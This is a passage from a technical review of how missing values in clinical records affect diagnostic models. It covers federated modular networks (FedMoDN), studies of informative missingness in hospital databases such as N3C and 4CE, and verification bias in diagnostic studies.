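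Trottet and colleagues trained MoDN on records of 3,192 children under five who came to nine outpatient departments in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, with fever. Staff used a digital questionnaire that chose later questions based on earlier answers, and the records contain over 200 different sets of questions. MoDN's F1 averaged 0.749 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.651 for logistic regression and 0.620 for an ordinary neural network, both of which had missing values filled with the mean. MoDN had no advantage on malaria, which a rapid test predicts almost by itself.

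They also simulated imperfect interoperability by splitting the children into a "source" clinic with 2,068 and a "target" clinic with 516, then deleting randomly chosen variables at the source until the two shared 90, 80 or 60% of their variables. The target clinic reused the source's encoders, added encoders for the variables that only it recorded, and trained them all on its own patients. Even with 60% overlap, the resulting model performed as well as one trained on both clinics' pooled records. Accuracy was similar when the target left the imported encoders unchanged and trained only the new ones, which would suit a clinic whose regulator has already approved the original model.

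The 2023 design used the pattern of missing answers only to infer the order of the questions. The researchers then trained the encoders in that order. They warn that they cannot guarantee the model's performance if a clinic asks its questions in a different order.

### Averaging one module at a time

The federated version, FedMoDN, has the same parts. Trottet and colleagues, who developed it, changed the training so that the encoders run in a new random order at every step, so the network has to predict from any subset of variables in any order.

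Each site receives only the encoders for variables it records and the decoders for diagnoses it makes. After local training, the server averages each module separately. If $H_m$ is the set of sites that trained module $m$, and $\psi_{h,m}$ are the parameters that site $h$ returns for it, the new shared parameters are

$$\psi_m = \frac{1}{|H_m|}\sum_{h\in H_m}\psi_{h,m}$$

Sites that never record a variable have no influence on its encoder, so useful parameters are not averaged with untrained ones. All sites that do train a module count equally, regardless of how many patients they have.

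The rule also removes the dilution that ordinary averaging provides. In the earlier example where only Foya recorded malaria, the shared coefficient took eight rounds to pass half of Foya's value. With averaging by module, Foya's malaria encoder would become the federation's malaria encoder after one round. Any clinic that later started testing for malaria would receive an encoder that had only run on patients with Ebola.

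### FedMoDN in Tanzania and Rwanda

The main test used records from ePOCT+, a digital tool that guides health workers through consultations with sick children under 15. The dataset covers about 130,000 visits to 92 facilities, 60 in Tanzania and 32 in Rwanda. Trottet and colleagues trained the models on only 30 facilities with at most 500 patients each, because small facilities have the most to gain from a shared model. Those 30 facilities had at most 15,000 patients in total, including those in the internal test. The external test used 18 other facilities, chosen at random.

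The models used 30 variables to predict eight diagnoses, including malaria, anaemia and bacterial pneumonia. The main baseline was FedMLP, a conventional federated network with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. To strengthen it, the researchers filled missing values with the mean, hid some inputs at random during training to prepare the network for gaps, and added a penalty that kept each site's parameters close to the shared ones.

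At the 18 external facilities, FedMoDN had a mean AUPRC of 0.80 and FedMLP 0.77. Both did better than a modular network trained on the pooled records of the 30 facilities. Trottet and colleagues suggest that pooling gives larger facilities more influence, while federated averaging weights all facilities equally, which may keep the model from overfitting to a few.

Hiding values in the internal test records widened FedMoDN's lead over FedMLP. With no values hidden, FedMoDN's AUPRC was 4% higher than FedMLP's in relative terms. Its lead rose to 12% with 30% of the remaining values hidden, 15% with half hidden and 22% with 70% hidden. At 70%, FedMLP did worse on average than modular networks that each facility had trained alone.

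Another experiment restricted what each site could contribute to training, while the test records kept all variables:

| What each facility kept for training | FedMoDN | FedMLP |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of the 30 variables, chosen at random | slightly lower AUPRC | coped adequately |
| 5 of the 8 diagnoses, chosen at random | slightly lower AUPRC | collapsed |
| Both restrictions | slightly lower AUPRC | collapsed |

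FedMLP collapsed because facilities that made different diagnoses were training shared parameters for different purposes. Its local and averaged parameters diverged much more than those of FedMoDN, in which a facility never changes the decoder for a diagnosis it doesn't make. This helps clinics that offer different services, but it has little to do with whether a model learns from gaps in the data.

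The researchers tested two ablations, each with one part of the design removed. One ran the encoders in a fixed order instead of a random one, and the other made predictions only after encoding all the recorded values instead of step by step. When a moderate or high share of values was hidden, both did worse than FedMLP, even though they still skipped the encoders of missing values. Skipping alone therefore does not make a network robust, and the random order and step-by-step predictions are also essential.

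### Random gaps and a branching questionnaire

The hidden values and the variables withheld from each facility were chosen at random, without regard to diagnosis. Such experiments mainly test whether a model still works with less information, and do not reproduce a practice like Foya's.

Part of FedMLP's decline might still come from reliance on gaps. The ePOCT+ records had systematic gaps before any values were hidden, so a model could have learned that children without a malaria test do not have malaria. Hiding the test results of children who do have malaria would then mislead it. The published comparison cannot separate this effect from the loss of information.

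Trottet and colleagues also tested FedMoDN on synthetic datasets with deliberately biased recording. They report in the main article that the model was resilient to systematic recording bias, but give the details and results only in a supplementary note. *FedMoDN*, the abstract of a workshop version, describes the modular approach as significantly more robust to systematic bias than a conventional network, but gives no figures. Synthetic data are a reasonable place to start because the developers know the true relationships. The reassurance these tests offer depends on the rule used to create the bias. Deleting values from most patients with one diagnosis is a weaker test than deleting them from all of those patients, as happened with malaria results at Foya.

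The clinical data are also limited because the models learned to predict diagnoses made by ePOCT+ itself, which is a branching questionnaire of the kind described earlier. For example, diarrhoea lasting less than 14 days leads directly to a diagnosis of acute diarrhoea, and diagnoses of malaria and anaemia depend on the corresponding tests. A child without a malaria test should therefore rarely have a malaria diagnosis in the data, whether or not the child had malaria.

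The 18 external facilities used the same tool with the same branches. A model that had learned how the branches relate to the diagnoses would do well there too, so the 0.80 does not show that FedMoDN would work in clinics with other recording rules. Trottet and colleagues used only some of the tool's variables, which left out many of the branching questions. They also trained a small decision tree to see how well simple rules explained the results, and concluded that such rules were not the main source of the models' accuracy. They propose testing next on a dataset collected without a decision tree.

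FedMoDN can also show how much each variable contributes to a prediction, by subtracting the probability without the variable from the probability with it. At one facility with few cases of malaria and anaemia, the locally trained network relied on implausible variables such as neck stiffness, while FedMoDN relied on the malaria test and the haemoglobin level, as a clinician would expect. But the subtraction combines the effect of a result with the effect of having a result at all, so at Foya the malaria test would have looked extremely important for diagnosing Ebola.

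### Does skipping an encoder hide the gap?

In the MoDN paper, Trottet and colleagues write that their modules "by design, cannot detect cross-feature patterns in missingness". The equations do not support a claim this strong, because each encoder receives the current state, which depends on the encoders that have already run. With four types of data in a fixed order, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible combinations of encoders, and each can produce a different state. With 30 variables, the number of combinations rises to about a billion.

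An encoder can leave a mark in the state that shows it ran, whatever the test result. For example, the malaria encoder could add 1 to the first number in the state for both positive and negative results. The Ebola decoder could then treat a 1 in that position as a sign that a malaria result was entered, and later encoders could combine the mark with other information. Training would strongly encourage this at Foya, because every patient for whom the malaria encoder ran had Ebola, so moving the state towards Ebola would always have reduced the error. The penalty on changes to the state slightly discourages such a mark but does not prevent it.

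Other work also suggests that when a network leaves out missing inputs, the set of remaining inputs can still convey which ones are missing, though less explicitly. *Why Pay More When You Can Pay Less* (2017) uses a network that reads only the recorded values, each paired with the name of its variable, and lists as an advantage that it "naturally distinguishes" a missing value from a recorded zero. In one design in *NANO* (2026), missing cells contribute no content, but their column positions remain available for prediction. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) compares leaving out missing inputs with filling them with a meaningless value, and notes that the filled version may retain information about absence.

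FedMoDN's training does weaken the signal from a gap. Take Foya's 564 patients again, with malaria entries for 360 of the 450 who had Ebola and for none of the others. Suppose the model uses ten variables, everyone has the other nine, and those nine say nothing about Ebola for the patient in question. At triage, where no one has a malaria entry, the correct probability is 80%. A modular network flexible enough to recognise which encoders have run would give these predictions:

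| Variables encoded so far, not including malaria | Predicted probability of EVD at triage |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Five | 70% |
| All nine | 53% |
| Ordinary network, all nine variables and a filled gap | 44% |

Before any encoder has run, the network makes a training prediction for all 564 patients, so it learns the correct Ebola rate. After the nine other encoders have run but the malaria encoder has not, it makes a prediction for all 204 patients without a malaria entry. It does so for only a tenth of the 360 patients with an entry, those for whom malaria came last in the random order. These 36 patients all have Ebola, so the rate becomes 126 out of 240. The protection is therefore strongest early in a consultation and weakens as more of the record is entered.

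The same reasoning explains some of the ablation results. A network that predicts only at the end never makes a prediction without the malaria encoder for a patient whose malaria entry was recorded, which brings the 44% back. With a fixed order, the result depends on where malaria comes. If it always comes last, the network makes a prediction without it for every patient, so the gap carries no information. If it always comes first, the later predictions without it come only from patients who have no entry, so the gap is informative.

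This matters for the MIMIC experiment because MultiModN processed the four types of data in a fixed order. Its small loss in the flipped test could partly reflect where the deleted type came in that order. Repeating the test with each of the four types deleted in turn would show whether it does.

None of this training protects against a misleading entry. If Port Loko received Foya's malaria encoder and no other site had corrected it, nearly every patient there would get a high predicted probability of Ebola, and AUROC might not reveal the error. Researchers could test for this problem by deleting a test result from the record of every patient without the disease, training a modular federation on those records, and checking the predicted probabilities at sites that test everyone.

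Researchers differ on whether to hide the gaps from a model. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) gives the model a record of which types of data each patient has, on the grounds that clinicians' choices of tests are informative. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) describes conventional models as functions of both the recorded values and the pattern of gaps, and tries to remove the resulting bias. A network that skips missing inputs falls between these approaches, because it doesn't receive the pattern of gaps as an input but can often reconstruct it.

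### Hospitals with incompatible records

Some federated methods aim to train models across hospitals whose databases have different columns. *Neuro-Symbolic Federated Learning over Heterogeneous Data-Views* (Molaei, Fatemi and colleagues, 2026) represents each hospital's records as a graph. Each patient and each variable is a point, and a link joins a patient to a variable if the hospital recorded that variable for that patient. Links also join patients with similar values. A neural network updates each patient's representation with information from the linked points, then predicts the outcome. All hospitals use a common list of variable names, but each builds its graph from the variables it records.

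As in FedMoDN, a missing value contributes nothing and doesn't need to be filled in. The averaging differs because Molaei and colleagues weight hospitals by number of patients. If only Foya recorded malaria, its updates would get 6.7% of the weight instead of 100%, but over many rounds its practice would still spread, as it does with ordinary averaging.

The researchers tested the method on covid-19 data from four English hospital trusts and two American intensive-care databases, after deleting variables at random from some sites. Its AUROC was 1.2 to 5.0% higher, in relative terms, than that of Knowledge Filtering, which they call the strongest existing method. Ordinary FedAvg, limited to the variables that all sites shared, did worse than models that hospitals trained alone, which is a strong argument against discarding every variable that some site lacks.

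In a fourth dataset, three sites had different types of data for predicting strokes in an emergency department. Molaei and colleagues report that their method's AUROC at the second site was 0.721, a gain of 0.18 over Knowledge Filtering's 0.542. But Knowledge Filtering scored lowest of all the methods there, and the gain over another existing method, which reached 0.698, was about 0.02. The average across all three sites is more persuasive, at 0.795 for their method and 0.719 for the best existing one. AUPRC remained very low, at 0.030, because strokes were rare in the data.

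Molaei and colleagues prove that adding an unlinked point for a variable the hospital never records changes neither the predictions nor the training. Kailahun's missing malaria column would therefore have no direct effect. The proof does not cover Foya, where only some patients have a link to the malaria point and having one identifies a patient as an Ebola patient.

Under the published formulas, the links may even be more informative than the results. Each link is described as carrying the recorded value as a weight, but the formula for updating a patient's representation omits that weight. As printed, a positive and a negative malaria test would send the same information from the malaria point, and the values would matter only for finding similar patients. The software may well use the weights, but no experiment tested what happens when the links depend on the outcome.

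Another approach is to make the databases compatible before training. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) presents a system that maps each site's variables onto a shared schema, which made a diabetes dataset and an intensive-care dataset fully compatible. *FedLLM-Align* (2025) avoids the mapping by turning each record into text, which a fixed language model converts into numbers for a small shared classifier. It outperformed existing federated methods at predicting heart disease and at predicting which customers would leave a bank. Both systems address differences in how sites name and store variables. The Ebola Data Platform also resolved those differences, but doing so does not change which patients have a malaria entry.

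In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), three complex methods designed for missing data did not reliably outperform a simple baseline either, when tested on hospital data at different rates of missingness. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that some methods are trained under unrealistic conditions. The published instructions for one of them start from a model trained on complete versions of the same records, which a hospital with real gaps would not have.

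## Observational studies of hospital records: how much recording varies and what it reveals

Unlike researchers who delete data for an experiment, those who study ordinary hospital records have no written rule for why values are missing, so they have to infer it from which ones are missing. The large databases that hospitals built during the covid-19 pandemic let them do this across many sites at once, and show that recording varies widely between sites even for something as simple as body temperature.

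### How much completeness varies between sites

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) is a central repository of American health records from over 9 million patients. In *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data*, Sidky, Young and colleagues (2023) checked whether its records could support a study of the antiviral drug remdesivir. They counted how many adults in hospital with covid-19 between March 2020 and September 2021 had at least one temperature recorded during their stay. The share ranged from 0 to 100% across 67 contributing health systems, with a median of 41.4%.

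Hospitals presumably took the temperature of nearly all these patients, so most of the missing readings must have been lost between the bedside and the repository. N3C accepts records in four data formats and converts them to one. Some partners' original formats limited what they could send, but others used formats that support vital signs, and their data still lacked many of them.

Sidky and colleagues removed partners in three steps:

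1. They dropped partners that lacked more than 70% of the data on five basic measurements: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and body mass index. This left 26.
2. They dropped partners that had shifted the dates in their records by more than a week, because treatments and virus variants changed quickly.
3. They dropped partners whose share of missing laboratory values, or its variation over time, was more than two standard deviations out of line with the overall figure.

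The exclusions removed 78% of the partners and 86% of the patients, leaving 15 partners and 43,462 of the original 307,193 patients. (The paper's methods section gives the number of partners as 12.) Sidky and colleagues considered this loss acceptable in exchange for a more internally valid study population. But the results of a drug study on these patients might not apply to the excluded hospitals if those hospitals had different patients or treatment practices.

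Even the remaining partners had large gaps. The table shows the share of patients with no recorded value during a stay of at least two days.

| Measurement | Patients with no recorded value |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 10% |
| Body temperature | 12% |
| Body mass index | 24% |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 57% |
| White blood cell count | 65% |
| Bilirubin (liver function) | 81% |
| C-reactive protein (inflammation) | 97% |
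| Ferritin (inflammation and iron stores) | 98% |

Doctors do not order ferritin routinely, and Sidky and colleagues expect it more often in the records of critically ill patients, so a missing result could reflect the patient's condition. Hospitals test creatinine in most inpatients, so when it is missing for 57% of them, the results probably did not reach the database. A model receives the same empty field in both cases.

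Exclusion rules like these also can't reliably detect a practice like Foya's, because they measure how much data is missing at a site, not whether the gaps depend on the outcome. In the earlier worked example, Foya had a malaria entry for 64% of its patients, so a rule excluding sites with more than 70% missing would have kept it. A site that lost half its temperature readings at random would have more missing data than Foya but would do less damage to the model.

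N3C's researchers could compare partners because all the records were in one place. The Consortium for Clinical Characterization of COVID-19 by EHR (4CE) works more like a federation. Each site keeps its patient records, runs the same queries on them, and uploads only tables of counts and averages. *International electronic health record-derived COVID-19 clinical course profiles* (Brat, Weber and colleagues, 2020), the consortium's first report, covered 96 hospitals in five countries, grouped into 23 sites. The network asked for values from 14 laboratory tests. Only three of the 23 sites (13%) sent values for all 14, and fewer than half sent values for at least 12.

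The network later grew to 342 hospitals at 46 sites in six countries. In *International Comparisons of Harmonized Laboratory Value Trajectories to Predict Severe COVID-19*, Weber, Hong and colleagues (2021) found that laboratory values varied much more between sites than between countries, so they analysed the data by site. Because these values are test results, the variation combines differences in patients' health with differences in whom each hospital tested. The paper gives a clearer measure of missing data from a trial of a published risk score, which needs a patient's age and three common blood tests. Only 11 sites had all the laboratory data required at admission. A federation that required complete inputs for even this small model would have lost about three-quarters of its sites.

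Differences also appear among hospitals that are the same type of data partner. *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results* examined hospitals of the Tokushukai Medical Group, which contribute to MID-NET, a Japanese database, and found that the amount of missing data differed between hospitals for some tests. The paper recommends handling missing data separately for each hospital.

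4CE then studied what researchers can learn from patterns in missing laboratory data (Tan, Getzen and colleagues, *Informative missingness*, 2023). The network's definition of severe covid-19 already relied on one such pattern. Weber and colleagues counted a patient as severely ill if the record contained any of several items, including certain drug orders, a code for mechanical ventilation, and a test of the oxygen pressure in arterial blood (PaO2), whatever its result. They chose these items because hospitals often recorded more direct measures, such as admission to intensive care, inconsistently or not at all.

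The definition is a reasonable way to find severely ill patients, since doctors seldom draw arterial blood from someone who is doing well. It would cause trouble if a developer used it as the outcome and PaO2 as an input, because every patient with a PaO2 value would be a severe case by definition, just as every patient with a malaria entry at Foya had Ebola. A hospital that ordered the test more freely would also appear to have more severe disease.

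### Sicker patients have fuller records

To test how closely the amount of data in a patient's record follows illness, researchers need a measure of illness that does not depend on the record. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used the class that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for a patient whose disease is a constant threat to life. Anaesthetists assign the class partly by examining the patient and talking to relatives and colleagues, so a record with little data affects it less.

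The study covered 10,000 patients at three hospitals in New York. For each patient, the researchers counted the days in the previous year with at least one laboratory result and the days with at least one medication order. Class 1 patients averaged 2.9 days with laboratory results, and class 4 patients averaged 9.4. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, type of admission and whether the case was an emergency, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

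A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results from the previous year, and over half had no medication orders. A complete-case analysis that required both would lose many healthy people and keep most of the very ill, so its sample would be sicker than the hospital's patients as a whole. If each site in a federation applied the same requirement, the shared model would learn mostly from the sicker patients at every site, and adding sites would not correct this.

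The amount of data in a record also depends on factors other than illness. Patients whose main diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the heart and circulation. Routine tests in pregnancy probably account for much of this. A model that treated many tests as a sign of danger would overestimate the risk to maternity patients unless its inputs also included the reason they were in hospital.

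Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, asked whether the fact that a laboratory test was ordered predicts a patient's survival, and whether it does so better than the test's result. They studied 272 kinds of test in the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year, and measured survival three years after that year ended.

They first modelled survival using each patient's age, sex and race, plus the missingness indicator $R$, a yes-or-no variable for whether the record contained the test, without its result. $R$ was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which include tests typical of routine check-ups.

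Of all patients, 95.0% survived, compared with 92.9% of those who had a white blood cell count. These figures imply that doctors ordered the test for about 48% of the patients who later died and 33% of those who lived. The recording factor in Bayes' rule is the ratio of these two rates, about 1.5. The factor at Foya was infinite, but a model could combine dozens of these smaller factors from different tests.

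In a second experiment, Agniel and colleagues compared the result of a test with its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result for 118 of 174 tests (68%). Some patients with normal white cell counts did worse than others with abnormal ones:

| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived (low count / high count) |
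|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 am | 85.4% | Test at 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% / 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test was associated with patients' survival, but the hour itself does not cause deaths. Doctors see mainly very sick patients at 4 am, so the time of the test reflects a judgement someone has already made about the patient. Whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained some of the association, but not all of it.

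A doctor placed each of these orders years before the researchers checked who had survived, and a model could use them at the moment of prediction, so they are not target leakage. The comparison exaggerates how much timing would add to a realistic model, because each model used only one test. A model with fifty results might already contain most of the information in the hour of one blood test. All the patients came from two hospitals in one city, so the figures cannot show whether a 4 am test means the same thing elsewhere.

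### How much accuracy comes from measurement patterns

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a modern model could predict complications from the pattern of testing alone. The researchers trained a transformer on about 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. The model uses 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications, such as kidney disease or infections, will first appear in a patient's record within about two years.

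The researchers tried to limit what the model could learn from doctors' choices. They used only 39 tests, all part of routine care, and averaged repeated tests from the same day, because repeats usually mean someone is worried. A separate network filled in every missing value, and the model received an indicator of 1 for every test, whether or not it had been measured. The inputs no longer showed directly which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day, but they still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

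To test how predictive that remaining information was, they built a comparison model that received only the number of measurements and their time span. Its mean AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Chance is 0.5, so the comparison model achieved nearly two-thirds of the full model's improvement over chance without using any test results.

Testing patterns may account for less than two-thirds of the full model's accuracy, because they overlap with test results. A patient with failing kidneys has both abnormal results and frequent tests, so the full model may get from the results what the comparison model gets from the counts. Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that their model depends mainly on results. As evidence, they scrambled which test was which, for example by entering sodium values as albumin, and the model's AUROC fell to 0.57. The scrambling left the amount of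 testing unchanged, so the trained model clearly needs the results. But scrambled values could ruin its predictions even if it had also learned something from the amount of testing. A stricter check would give every patient the same number and spacing of measurement days, train a new model and measure the loss in accuracy.

Blood tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the work-up that led to it, so the researchers repeated the evaluation without complications recorded in the first 90 days after the test period. Accuracy for predicting death did not change, and AUROC for the other groups of complications fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Most of the signal was therefore present well before the diagnosis.

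The model did less well on outside data, with a mean AUROC of 0.626 on MIMIC-IV (a later version of the Boston critical-care database) and 0.618 on an American myeloma registry. Lübberstedt and colleagues attribute much of the decline to differences in how German and American hospitals code diagnoses, but acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from differences between patients.

When the researchers retrained the model without the network that fills in missing values, accuracy in Munich hardly changed, but AUROC fell by 0.021 on MIMIC-IV and 0.015 on the registry. Without that network, the model could see which tests were missing. This information seems to have added nothing in Munich and done slight harm elsewhere, as one would expect if testing habits differ between hospitals. But the filled-in values may also have helped the original model, so the experiment does not settle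 whether seeing which tests were missing caused the drop.

### Should a model use the fact that a value is absent?

Researchers disagree about whether to let a model use information of this kind. Agniel and colleagues argue that the effects of healthcare processes carry a signal that can improve predictions, as long as developers model it explicitly, and they object to treating these effects as noise or a data quality problem. Lübberstedt and colleagues also consider the availability and timing of tests part of the signal, although they took steps to limit it.

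Evidence from intensive care supports this side. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same Boston database, to predict death in hospital and within 30 days. Adding indicators for which laboratory tests a patient had received produced a statistically significant improvement in the predictions, so the indicators held information that the results did not. They suggest that a missing test may reflect the opinion of the clinician who examined the patient. In *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024) likewise assume that clinicians typically order a test when they are concerned. They warn that methods designed for other kinds of missing data are inappropriate when results are missing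 for this reason, and compare several strategies on 105,198 hospital patients.

The objection is that a model trained this way works only while doctors keep ordering tests as they did before. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, adds that the model itself can change their behaviour, because doctors who learn that a variable predicts the outcome may start to measure it in more patients. A missing value then no longer means what it did in the training data. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing" and demonstrates it with synthetic data.

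In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 inpatients die. Doctors measure lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, in 80 of the patients who die and 180 of the 900 who survive. A simple model whose only input is whether a lactate value exists would estimate a 31% risk of death for patients who have one (80 of 260) and 2.7% for those who do not (20 of 740). If the hospital then changed its testing policy, these estimates could be wrong even if the patients stayed the same.

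| Who gets a lactate test | Average predicted risk | True average risk | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors worry about, as in training | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Everyone | 31% | 10% | 0.50 |
| A random half | 17% | 10% | 0.50 |
| No one, because of a shortage | 2.7% | 10% | 0.50 |

The second row shows Groenwold's case. The hospital adopts the model, learns that lactate matters and tests everyone, which triples the model's predicted risk for the average patient. If the hospital tested no one, the model would predict low risk for every patient. A model that also used the lactate result and other variables would keep some of its ability to rank patients, but its risk estimates would shift in the same direction.

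The two sides have mostly studied different situations. The gains come from models trained and tested on patients from the same hospitals, usually from the same years, while the warnings rest on theory and on synthetic data in which researchers simulated a change in practice. Both can therefore be right, and which one applies depends on the hospital where the model will run.

Using the absence of a test as a predictor is reasonable if staff decide on the test before the prediction is made, if the model stays in the hospital that trained it, and if someone monitors how often doctors order each test and retrains the model when this changes. The prediction also has to give doctors new information. When a model raises a patient's risk because a doctor ordered lactate, it partly repeats that doctor's suspicion. This may still help a manager allocate beds across a hospital, but it does little for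 the doctor who ordered the test.

The objection is stronger if the model will move to another hospital or if adopting it will prompt more testing. The first condition applies to a federation from the start. Even if every site's practice were stable, one shared coefficient could not fit sites with different recording factors. Site-specific parameters could capture each site's own factor, in line with the advice from MID-NET to treat hospitals separately, but they would also capture a misleading factor like Foya's.

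A direct test would compare two versions of a model, one with missingness indicators and one without, before and after a real change in practice, such as a hospital adding a test to its standard admission panel. If the version with indicators still performed better after the change, there would be much less reason to worry about changing practice. The comparison would need to include the predicted risks as well as AUROC.

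### Federated models on real records

Few federated studies can show what happens when hospitals with different recording habits train a model together. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* that most published studies of federated learning in healthcare simulate a federation with data from a single institution. Others use several hospitals with a common owner. For example, *Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* trained models on data from 4,029 covid-19 patients at five hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York.

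Burkhart and colleagues used records of 122,251 hospital stays that involved intensive care, drawn from three independent American health systems: Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (the source of MIMIC), Northwestern Medicine, and the University of Chicago Medical Center. Experts had already mapped all three sets of records to a shared format, the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format. Clinicians and data scientists from eight health systems developed the format to make this kind of research possible, according to *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*.

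Their models are similar to the large language models behind chatbots, but smaller. The software turns each hospital stay into a sequence of tokens, one for each event, such as a transfer between departments or a dose of a drug. A laboratory test produces one token when a doctor orders it and another, with the result, when the laboratory reports it. The model learns to predict the next event from those before it. A test order is therefore both an input and a prediction target, so the model's training explicitly includes each hospital's testing habits.

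After training, the model condenses the first 24 hours of a stay into a list of numbers. A simple classifier uses these numbers to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and mechanical ventilation. The researchers compared this with two conventional methods. Logistic regression received a yes-or-no indicator for each kind of event, and LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, received the number of times each event occurred.

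| Model | Mean AUROC at the training site | Mean AUROC at another site | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model, extended training | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| LightGBM on event counts | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression on event indicators | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

The two conventional models lost about three times as much accuracy as the event model when transferred. Their inputs are only which events a hospital recorded and how often, so one would expect differences in recording to harm them most. But these inputs also contain medical information, because the result tokens include the range each value falls in. The loss therefore cannot be attributed to recording practices alone.

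The comparison may also favour the event model. From the method's description, each health system appears to have fitted the final classifiers on its own patients, even when the event model came from elsewhere. This would adapt the classifiers to local practice, while a transferred LightGBM model was not adapted. A fairer comparison would transfer the classifiers along with the event model, or refit part of the conventional models at the new site.

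Training on several sites together brought little benefit. Pooling all the records raised the event model's mean AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. In a version of the model that saw the data only once, federated training with FedAvg came within 0.011 to 0.024 of pooled training. A variant with momentum, which carries part of each round's change into the next, did about as well. It differed from models that each system had trained alone by +0.001 in Chicago, −0.002 at Northwestern and −0.008 in Boston. A shared model helped mainly when a site had few patients of its own, and local models became competitive after roughly 3,000 training examples.

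Pooling the records hardly helped either, so Burkhart and colleagues conclude that averaging parameters is not the main obstacle. They point to differences that remain after conversion to a shared format, including how often patients are measured, biases in who gets measured, treatment practices and "documentation density" (how much staff write down). They suggest that future training methods should separate patients' physiology from each institution's habits, because learning both helps a model predict the next event.

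The researchers list documentation alongside differences in patients and in how common each outcome is, but no experiment in the study isolates it. They could easily run one by deleting every order token, retraining the models and checking whether accuracy fell at the home site but held up better elsewhere. Recording practice may also affect the outcomes, since five of the 12 are abnormal laboratory results, which can appear in a record only if someone tested the patient.

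The shared format can create differences between sites. Burkhart and colleagues used the Boston records to build the list of tokens and to set the cut-offs that divide results into ranges, then applied both to the other two systems. They acknowledge that this may have affected the institutions differently. A kind of event that Boston never recorded would have had no token of its own in Chicago's data, even if it was useful there.

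### Why a value is missing

Hospital records can show that missing values are correlated with survival or are more common at one site than another, but they rarely contain the reason a value is missing. For the N3C patients with no creatinine value, a doctor may not have ordered the test, the result may have stayed in a separate computer system, or the conversion to the common format may have dropped it. The first reason depends on the patient and could help predict an outcome. The other two depend on the partner's software, so a model trained on them would be using technical faults as clinical signs.

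Repeated measurements raise the same difficulty. In the first 4CE report, the daily number of creatinine tests fell to a fifth of its peak within 7 to 15 days, depending on the site. Brat and colleagues list death, discharge and less frequent testing as possible causes. They also found that C-reactive protein levels fell over time among patients who stayed in hospital. These patients may have been getting better, or doctors may have kept testing mainly those who were improving.

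Some data are missing for reasons outside the hospital. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, point out that a patient may receive care at several institutions, so one hospital's records can lack critical events that another recorded in full. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* adds that age, income and access to care influence how complete a patient's data are. A field may therefore be empty because the patient could not afford a visit, and a model that treats the gap as a sign of good health would underestimate the risk for such patients.

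More data of the same kind would not resolve these questions. The study of Japanese hospitals attributes the differences it found to factors such as patients' backgrounds, but MID-NET holds no data on the hospital-level factors that affect missingness. Asking the people who fill in the records can reveal more. *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies*, a qualitative study, followed data from HIV clinics to data scientists and public health departments. It found three causes of missing data that look the same in the finished records: some clinicians felt uncomfortable asking patients about their social circumstances, clinicians differed in what they wrote down, and the software lacked standard fields for the answers.

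## Observational studies of who is tested for the disease itself

A diagnosis can be missing from a patient's record for the same reasons a creatinine value can. Confirming a disease requires a test, and doctors decide whom to test. Gaps in the outcome are harder to notice than gaps in an input because developers use the outcome both to train the model and to score it, so the same gap can distort the model and hide the distortion.

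### Verification bias

If only some patients receive the confirming test, the accuracy measured in those patients can differ from the accuracy in all patients. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most people with an abnormal scan agree to the biopsy their doctors strongly recommend, but few people with a normal scan have one.

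| Scan result | People scanned | People biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

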